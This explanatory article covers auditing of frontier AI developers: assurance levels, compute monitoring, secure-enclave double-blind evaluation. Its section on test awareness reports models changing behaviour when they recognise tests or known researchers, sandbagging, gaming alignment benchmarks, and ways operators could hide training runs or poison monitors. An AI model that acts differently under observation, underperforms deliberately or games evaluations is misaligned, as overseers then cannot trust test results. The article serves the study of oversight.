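Auditors have to guard against tests that give wrong results. A test may not measure what its name suggests, or may barely resemble how people use the product. The auditors may not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or the model may perform badly on purpose. A company could also make a test unreliable by training the model on it. The authors want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the auditors' questions and the model's answers without permission. Auditors can also hide distinctive "canary" text among the questions. If a later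 model recognises the text, it has probably trained on the test.

Before the auditors finish, the company can respond at fixed points by correcting factual errors, supplying evidence the auditors missed and answering their preliminary conclusions. An arbitrator can deal with remaining disagreements. The auditors document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record with their own replies.

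This is fair to the company and probably makes the report more accurate, but it also lets the company argue about the verdict while claiming to correct the facts. The written record discourages this, but mainly if someone outside the company can read it. The paper also predicts that companies will sometimes fix problems before the results are published. Such fixes are good for safety and are much of the point of an audit, but a public report that describes only the repaired system would make the company look more careful than it was.

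The audit report gives the scope, the assurance level, the auditors' conclusions and their reasons, any reservations, and recommendations for fixing problems. It also lists what the auditors left out and why, including anything the company would not let them see. With the full report and the same access, another auditor should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

The full report would go only to the company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the company could publish with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to redact, an arbitrator would decide, or a standards body once one existed.

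Redacting some parts of the report does more harm than redacting others. The public doesn't need to know exactly how auditors got around a safeguard. But if Larkspur's summary omits that the auditors never saw the engineers' model, readers can't avoid the first abstraction error. What the audit excluded should therefore be among the last things a company is allowed to redact.

### How long does a finding last?

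An audit of a fast-changing product can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes.

| What auditors check | When |
|---|---|
| Slow-changing parts of the organisation, such as governance, safety culture and security | In depth, perhaps once or twice a year |
| Particular events, such as a training run, a release or a serious incident | When they happen |
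| Fast-changing behaviour, such as the product's responses, its settings and how people use it | Continuously, with automated monitoring that raises an alert |

They also want findings to lapse. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model, its safety settings and the way customers reach it. It would also define which changes are material, meaning big enough to require another review. After such a change, the certificate would lose some or all of its force until the auditors had reviewed it. Other fields have similar rules, such as aviation, where a company has to apply for an amendment to its approval if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements. A simpler option is to give the certificate an expiry date.

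Larkspur's certificate would clearly need a review once the chatbot could browse the web and run code. It is harder to decide whether loosening the filter should also require one. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but nobody has agreed on how much an AI system must change before auditors have to look again. Auditors would never finish if the threshold were too low, because companies update their products all the time, but a high threshold could let Larkspur loosen its filter ten times, staying under the threshold each time, and end up with a very different product. A sensible rule would be to compare each new version with the one the auditors tested, instead of with the version just before it.

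Under the proposal, companies would also tell their auditors about planned changes in advance. That would save work, but a careless company may not realise that a change matters, and a dishonest one may keep quiet. Automated monitoring is supposed to catch both kinds of omission, which is why the proposal depends on it so heavily. Auditors would need a lot of new software before they could rely on it.

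### What standards can auditors apply?

Auditors need criteria to measure a company against, but Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both widely accepted and detailed enough. Existing regulations contain few substantive standards. They generally require a company to have a safety and security policy, but only some require the policy to be detailed or to meet particular criteria.

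An auditor can fall back on the company's own policy, but this rewards vague policies. If Larkspur promises only to consider the risk of cyberattacks before a major release, it can pass by showing notes from a single meeting. A rival that promises to hold back any model that completes more than a tenth of a set of hacking tasks would fail if it released such a model. The authors see this danger, so they want auditors to judge a company against informal best practice as well as its own promises.

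There are so few frontier companies, though, that best practice may be little more than what the audited company and its rivals already do. If they all neglect the models that only their staff use, the auditor has no better example in the industry to cite. Practices from other industries, such as banks' controls on staff access, might then be a more useful guide.

A long rulebook would have problems of its own. Standards bodies often take years to revise a standard, while AI capabilities can change within months. And when a measurement becomes a target, companies tend to improve the number instead of what it was supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The authors propose setting general goals that last and letting the detailed practices change often. They also mention, without endorsing it, the idea that governments could set a maximum level of risk for companies and leave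 private bodies to work out how to stay below it.

That would supply the missing pass mark, but only if somebody could measure the risk. Commenting on a US proposal in June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that there were not yet the necessary evaluation methods, a supply of certified assessors, or measures for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The institute worried that Congress could quickly override state AI laws and then wait years for the methods that were supposed to replace them.

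Like the evaluators' standard AEF-1, what AVERI and its allies have offered since January is more about how outsiders should work than about how safe a company has to be. In September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier AI company to give independent evaluators a place inside the company. The signatories want evaluators to examine the company's systems, significant incidents of real-world harm, and its practices in training, deployment, oversight, operations and safeguards. This is close to the company-wide view in AVERI's founding paper, and it suggests the idea has support well beyond AVERI. But evaluators with this access would still have to decide for themselves what counts as good enough.

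Other groups have produced material that could go into audit criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the AI industry, published *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) in September 2025, when the US standards agency NIST had only an outline of a standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. In 2026 the forum published briefs on securing AI agents and on reporting and responding to incidents. Its member companies know these subjects well, but they would also be among the first to be audited against criteria based on their advice. In February, academics at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a paper on open problems in frontier AI risk management, and in April they published another on determining the state of the art.

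Accountants have come closest to offering a product that companies can buy. Desai described a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a service company protects its systems and data, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Quarterly technical tests should catch some configuration drift, although a product can change many times in three months. Because AIUC-1 covers agents, it could not by itself show whether a frontier developer has a dangerous model that only its staff use.

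The six companies that signed the White House's AI accord now have to write the minimum internal standards they promised. They will first announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, as Stan reported, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. An auditor could then check whether each company meets its own minimum, but would need another source to judge whether that minimum is high enough.

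## How much confidence can an audit give?

Two auditors can hold a company to the same standard and reach the same verdict, yet deserve very different amounts of trust if one spent three weeks sending questions to a chatbot and the other spent two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence it can give.

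An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An auditor could find at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers could easily mistake the level for a safety rating, and a company that advertised its "AAL-2 audit" might have little reason to correct them.

The scale extends one that other industries already use. Accountants offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and aviation and nuclear power also use the term "reasonable assurance". In the table, gray-box access means auditors see some of a model's internals, and white-box access means they see all of them.

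| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| **Access** | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Gray-box access to important systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; safety cases; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; training data; full compute accounting; any process, decision or relevant employee | The same, plus tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure and short-notice visits to sites |
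| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red teaming; document review | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer red teaming; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automated monitoring; research on models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; taking sample chips apart; separate audit teams; attacks on the verification tools |
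| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion among several parties | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
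| **Who audits** | One organisation or a small team | Accredited evaluators under a lead auditor | Several accredited auditors, whom the company does not pay | Lead auditors and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Forecast in January 2026** | Possible already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

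The paper describes the costs as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". The two later dates also depended on large investments starting soon. In January, the paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

AVERI's paper concedes that some professions would not call AAL-1 an audit. It includes the level because even a short outside review is better evidence than a company's own claims, and it counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples.

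### One claim at four levels

To see the differences more easily, suppose Larkspur, the fictional company whose records left 13 million chip-hours unexplained, says it has disclosed every large training run it has made.

At AAL-1, someone at Larkspur gives the auditors a formal written statement about how the company trains its models, and the auditors talk to a few key people about who is responsible for what. The auditors have no records of computing use, so they don't learn about the missing chip-hours. The formal statement still gives a little more confidence than a blog post, because a named person has to answer for it.

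At AAL-2, auditors see how Larkspur divided its computing power among its projects, read samples of its training logs and interview engineers. They could find the gap and ask about it. If an engineer says that 6,000 chips stood idle during cooling system repairs, they can look for the repairs in other records. This would expose poor bookkeeping, and perhaps a project that management had forgotten. But Larkspur wrote the records, so the auditors would find no gap if it had entered a secret training run as work for customers.

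AAL-3 auditors take their own measurements. Automated tools monitor the machines month after month, and the logs carry cryptographic evidence of their origin. This includes "proof of training", which is evidence that a declared run produced a declared model. In the paper's sample conclusion, compute accounting confirms "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". That claim covers only runs above the threshold, so a smaller run could still escape notice.

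At AAL-4, the auditors stop trusting the equipment too. They take some of the chips apart to look for tampering and use hardware attestation, which gives cryptographic evidence of the code a chip is running. They make unannounced visits and offer bounties to employees who report computing power missing from Larkspur's accounts. Several teams work separately, so Larkspur would have to fool all of them.

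Researchers have made progress on the measurements this would need, for example by monitoring the electricity supply. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that software could distinguish AI training from other work in cooperative data centres, but that nobody had systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise the training.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ran such a test in October on simulated power data. A large training run repeats the same cycle of work, which gives its power use a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of runs when the operator hid nothing, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways of hiding a run, only one worked. At its strongest, this technique concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations,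 but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model while using this technique.

A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used 23.4 hours of real measurements of the current supplying an AI chip. The monitor was trained to recognize permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator had inserted training between permitted tasks, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain, but if each of Larkspur's 50,000 chips had its own monitor and performed the same way, the auditors would get about 136,000 false alarms a day. They would therefore need some way of combining the signals.

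The more serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while the auditors are first recording permitted work, which would teach the monitor to treat training as normal. The monitor could then miss hidden training, and no alarm would reveal the fault. Auditors could use this equipment at AAL-3, but they would have to install it with the level of suspicion that AAL-4 calls for.

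### Catching mistakes and catching lies

Auditors look for errors at every level from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they also look for deliberate deception, which requires additional work of a different kind.

Random sampling is better at finding mistakes than deliberate concealment. Suppose 5% of a company's release records contain errors. An auditor who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and can improve the odds by checking more. But if the company left a dangerous model out of the records, the auditor could read every page and still not find it. AAL-2 audits assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors, so a suspicious outsider cannot rely on them to rule out deception.

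AAL-3 removes most of this problem by letting auditors examine anything over a period of years. They still have to assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to exploit every opening would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AVERI's paper draws on arms control to define AAL-4, because the literature on auditing has no established definition of "very high assurance". A government that signs a weapons treaty with a rival can't assume good faith. It needs to know that it would notice cheating, even by a state with plenty of money and skill, early enough to respond. AAL-4 applies the same test to an AI company. It is intended for agreements between the United States and China on basic safety standards, although the paper says domestic regulators might eventually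 need it too. Governments would probably have to take part, since a treaty needs enforcement and some auditors would need security clearances.

The paper recommends something much more modest, with AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These might be companies that produced a system in the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available. The latest version sets no deadline for AAL-2, although a news summary, *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, reported one of a year.

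This is a reasonable place to start, because few people can do the work and a short audit of every company would be better than none. But neither of the recommended levels can detect an undisclosed training run, so even if every company complied, outsiders would still have to trust Larkspur's claim. Cost is probably not the main reason to stop at these levels, since several million dollars a year is little to a company with 50,000 AI chips.

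### What stands in the way of the higher levels

An auditor can confirm that every document they are given is accurate and still be missing a crucial one. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. It is especially hard at AI companies because a small action can have large consequences. An employee can quickly switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting would not catch either action, since neither uses much computing power, and this is one reason for the whistleblower bounties.

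Even for training, the electricity monitors only work on machines that the auditors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) distinguishes checking declared computing power from ruling out undeclared computing power, and offers a method only for the first. If Larkspur rented chips through another firm, the monitors at its own data centres would not detect their use.

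Proof of training has other difficulties. In one version, the company saves snapshots of the model during training and records the order in which it used the data. The auditor then repeats some of the steps to check that they lead from one snapshot to the next. But fast training systems don't produce exactly the same numbers twice, so an honest company could fail a strict comparison. Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees, but in June *OVIG* (2026) described them as still computationally demanding and hard to use at scale for routine training of large models. It proposes a less demanding check that tolerates small differences. With early 2027 only weeks away, these difficulties make the forecast for AAL-3 look optimistic, at least for the full version.

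At the higher levels, auditors also have to keep monitoring the company. One option is to put people inside it, as US regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommended giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. People on site can notice things that no one thought to log. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also warned that auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them.

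The technical option is to use tools that report changes automatically. A data diode, for example, is a connection that carries information in only one direction. It could send out a small, agreed signal that a data centre was still running the audited model, without letting anyone outside send commands in.

Auditors often most need to see a company's most sensitive information. Brundage's comparison with arms control applies here too, since an inspector who examines a warhead closely enough to confirm it is real may learn how to build one. The simple remedies are to vet the auditors and divide the secrets among them so that nobody learns everything. According to MINT Research, AVERI tried a more technical remedy in August, when it tested a Google model inside a secure enclave. This protected hardware hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI.

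Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Anybody could check the proof without trusting an auditor. But somebody has to choose the statement in advance. For example, a proof that a company applied a certain filter to every request would not cover problems that nobody had thought to check for. AAL-3 auditors are supposed to have the authority to investigate anything that worries them, and cryptography alone seems unlikely to replace that.

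### When the model knows it is being tested

A company might cheat in an audit, but a model might also behave differently when tested, without anyone at the company having planned it. In April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed the "Volkswagen problem", the difficulty of making safety tests deception-proof. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Engineers call such a mechanism a defeat device, and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* applies the term to AI systems that detect a test and secretly change their behaviour.

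AAL-2 auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use. That would catch a company that had handed over a specially prepared model. A similar check would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars in the laboratory were the same as the cars on the road.

#### The Transluce study

Transluce's August 2026 experiment provides some of the most detailed evidence that models behave differently depending on who the user is. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; invented people with the same employers as the first group; celebrities from outside AI; and ordinary Americans. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows the model the user's email address, so the researchers changed that address and a short file about the user. They asked Claude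 to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. It also rated its chance of solving the hard problems 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. It stopped to reason more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas. The shifts with the invented employees were in the same direction but smaller.

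Some individual effects were much larger than these averages. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender's that way. So recognition does not simply make a model behave better. On average, outright refusal rates hardly changed.

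The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

This is good evidence that models notice who they are talking to, but weaker evidence that an audit would reach the wrong verdict. The researchers chose their main tasks after those tasks had shown an effect in a pilot, where some tasks with more clear-cut answers had shown none. They also mostly measured responses to fixed questions and did not test how well models performed on critical work.

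More worrying for auditors, the user's identity appeared in less than 3% of the written reasoning traces from the latest Claude and GPT models, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The figure was 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

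An auditor could avoid giving a model some clues about who is asking by logging in as an ordinary customer. That is harder for an auditor who works inside the company with a company laptop and email address, which is how several proposals would keep deep access secure. The deepest audits could therefore give a model the most clues.

#### Does test awareness change behaviour?

A model may also recognise a test from the task itself. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. An evaluator whose model recognised the test without saying so would lack that warning and might publish a reassuring result.

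*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behavior when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that controlled simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But the model may have suspected a test more often when the task looked obviously dangerous, which could explain the difference. In one episode it reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*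 (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as those that did not.

More realistic tests help reduce test awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared conventional tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of ordinary use. On all three of its measures, the rate of test awareness in the simulations was within 2.6 times the rate in real use, and generally far closer to it than the rate in conventional tests. This is a big improvement, but a model could still use the remaining differences to detect a test and change its behavior.

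#### Which level would catch it?

None of the four would do so reliably. AAL-1 auditors can read a model's reasoning, which is becoming less informative on this point. AAL-2 auditors can also examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, the deliberate concealment of abilities during a test. An experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument* gives some reason for hope. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. But they knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave that way.

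AAL-3 comes closest, because its auditors can study a model's internals in full and monitor it in everyday use. Researchers caught Volkswagen in much the same way, by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt was less convinced, because random samples of past conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. If a model would misbehave only in some rare and important situation, auditors might find no evidence of the problem until it was too late.

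AAL-4 adds little because its extra tools are mostly for catching dishonest people. Hardware attestation can show that a chip is running exactly the approved model, but if that model contains the defeat device, the certificate will be accurate and still won't reveal it. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were "at least a few months" away from very sophisticated scheming, and those few months have now passed. They also thought auditors would eventually need techniques to rule out deception by machines as well as humans.

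Researchers can test such techniques by planting the problem in models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team altered five models so that others could try out methods of detecting sandbagging. In a similar exercise at Anthropic, a human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and wrongly flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Five models is a small sample, though, and the saboteurs were overt. A model that hides its intentions well would be harder to catch.

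Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, has a more basic doubt about the vocabulary of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about it that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A model may also score well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark. An AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Larkspur had run such a test honestly, on the right model, and reported the true score, but still not know whether the model was aligned or had learned to game the test.

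## What has AVERI built and tested?

A much simpler way for a model to get a misleadingly good score is to have been trained on the questions. AVERI tried to rule this out in its main experiment so far. In the summer of 2026, it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without letting Google see the questions and without seeing the model's weights itself. The partners published the method on 27 August. AVERI's other main technical work, BenchRisk, scores how far people can rely on a benchmark.

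### Either the questions or the weights

Models learn from so much text that test questions can get into their training data by accident, and a company could also put them there on purpose. Researchers call this contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, compares it to a student seeing an exam paper in advance, which makes even a perfect score mean little. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites a study of 31 models as strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of them.

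An evaluator normally reaches a closed model through its owner's API, the interface that lets outside software send text to the model. The owner's computers then receive the evaluator's questions in readable form. The owner can promise not to record them, and Isaac and colleagues write that such promises have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. But the evaluator can't check whether the owner keeps its promise, and accidents can still happen.

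The company could instead hand over the weights, and the evaluator could run the model on its own machines. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. But a closed model's weights are among the most valuable things its owner has, and they could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so companies almost never agree to share them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

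Secret questions don't prevent every kind of inflated score. Trask and colleagues mention a company, which MINT Research identifies as Meta, that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. A company could inflate its score this way even with questions that none of the versions had seen, because the best of 27 scores is usually partly luck. An auditor would also need to know how many versions the company had tried.

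### How a secure enclave works

The Google test avoided the dilemma by sending both secrets to a secure enclave, where in principle neither side could see them. A secure enclave is a protected computer, or part of one, that hides its contents even from the people who own and run the machine.

Engineers designed enclaves for a simpler problem. Suppose a hospital rents computers from a cloud company to analyse patients' records. The cloud company could read the records, or run a different program from the one the hospital ordered and send back false results.

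Encryption protects against the first danger. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who removed and examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

Attestation deals with the second. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to make digital signatures that nobody can forge. As the enclave starts up, it calculates a "hash" of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The chip signs the list of hashes. Before the hospital sends any records, it checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the software it expects. The hospital also makes the enclave include a new random number in the signed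 list, so the cloud company can't pass off an old list as a current one.

A matching hash is only useful if the hospital knows what the software does. If the enclave is running a program that copies patients' records to a stranger, attestation will only confirm that it is running that program. The software therefore has to be open to inspection or trustworthy for some other reason, with features such as remote login switched off. Ideally, anyone could rebuild it from its public source code and get the same hash.

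### The millionaires' problem

The hospital has one secret to protect from the cloud company, whereas in an AI evaluation, two users of the same enclave each have a secret to protect from the other. Trask and colleagues explain the difference with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other.

Say Ana has $40 million and Ben has $55 million. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Ana starts an enclave with this program, and both check the signed hashes. Then they send their encrypted bank balances and learn that Ben is richer. Ana can infer from this answer that Ben has more than $40 million, which even a perfect enclave couldn't prevent, but she learns nothing else.

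If one secret is a model and the other is a set of questions, this is almost a double-blind evaluation. Ana and Ben could both read the whole program, but the code that runs Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Neither side can safely approve code it can't read, because the hidden code might copy that side's secret out of the enclave.

Even a very secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two grids of numbers. The proposed solution therefore lets each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, Google could hide the order of Gemini's operations while still showing that none of them could leak the questions.

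The main software for all this is PySyft, made by the nonprofit OpenMined. A full evaluation goes roughly as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the enclave's signed hashes.
3. If they need to, they exchange a fake model and fake questions in the right format, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
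4. The company uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and its own code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, including the evidence about the blacked-out parts. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the questions through the model, sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on, and shuts down.

### The Gemini test

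Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on its own cloud service, using one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the engineering consortium MLCommons. No model had processed them before, and they covered subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then graded.

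According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published no safety score, so outsiders learned how the test worked but not how safe the model was.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the same model with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies. That seems right, since a government's questions about weapons could reveal what it knows about them.

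Trask and colleagues say that running a model in an enclave slows it down by less than 5%, but this comes from NVIDIA's 2023 figures for the H100, not from measurements of the Gemini test. They say the real bottleneck is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

An earlier trial had pointed to this problem. In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute to test the approach on a small scale, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old open-weight model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the data and running the model.

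Others had also built prototypes. In *Attestable Audits*, for example, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran benchmarks inside enclaves. The Gemini test was new because both sides put real secrets at risk. Trask and colleagues believe nobody had done this before with one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark. They are describing their own project, and half of the report's 30 authors list a Google affiliation, but MINT Research's account of the earlier trial supports their claim.

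### How far did AVERI have to trust Google?

AVERI had to trust Google more than the full design would require. To let AVERI check all the code, Google would have had to make Gemini run entirely on open-source components, which the partners decided was too much engineering for this project. Some of Google's code therefore stayed hidden, and AVERI knowingly accepted it without a check that it used only permitted operations. That check was supposed to show that hidden code could not leak the questions, so without it AVERI had to rely on the rest of the set-up and on Google's good faith.

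Google also supplied the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But outsiders can't rebuild a particular version and get the same hash, because the process uses private signing keys.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would normally take collusion between the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer. That gives a hospital some reassurance, because neither company has much reason to want its records. In the Gemini test, however, Google had a stake in the result because AVERI was testing its model, and it also ran the cloud service and verified the enclave.

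Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, and it had little to gain from looking because nobody was going to publish the score. But Isaac, Messing and Lum write without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", even though all three also co-wrote the technical report that lists these gaps. AVERI had much better protection than a promise, but it could not prove that Google was unable to see the prompts.

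The 2024 trial was better in this respect because neither Anthropic nor the British institute controlled the machine. It ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Google might not want to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's cloud, even encrypted, but it could let an independent organisation verify the attestation. That would probably be the easiest improvement to make before a more important test.

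The software had ties to Google as well. Andrew Trask, the report's first author, lists affiliations with both Google and OpenMined, and Google is among the early funders that OpenMined thanks in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. These ties matter less than control of the attestation, because outsiders can inspect PySyft's code.

Unintended flaws are a separate danger. A weakness in any layer of an enclave's software could expose its secrets. According to the account of the 2024 trial, earlier enclaves also had several kinds of hardware vulnerability, including "side channels", which let an attacker work out secrets from clues such as timing.

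#### A small, old model

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and the preview listed in Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* was 14 months old when the partners announced the test. They called it "frontier-class". The model almost certainly no longer counted as frontier AI under the founding paper's one-year limit, since Google already had better models when Flash-Lite came out.

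This matters because scaling the method up to larger models will take more than extra chips. The largest models have over a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 H100s. NVIDIA now offers newer chips that can work together in protected groups of up to eight. Trask and colleagues want to link many protected machines, but according to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model.

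### From one model to a whole company

The Gemini test covered one model's answers to one kind of question, a small part of the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want. The model's weights were in the enclave, but AVERI only sent in questions and read the answers. This is black-box access, which fits the lowest of the four assurance levels.

Trask and colleagues point out that some evaluators need a model's weights to study its internal activity or measure the probability it assigns to each word. If the company approved the code, an evaluator could do this work inside an enclave and take away only the results. This might be a bigger advance for auditing than keeping questions secret, because few private evaluators now see any of a model's internals.

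Even so, attesting the enclave's software would not show that the model inside is the one customers use. Larkspur, the invented company from earlier examples, could load its best-behaved model and pass the audit. Schnabl and colleagues propose letting users verify that they are talking to a model that has passed the audit. This would also help with configuration drift, since a changed model would no longer match the audited one. But Larkspur would have to run its public service in enclaves too.

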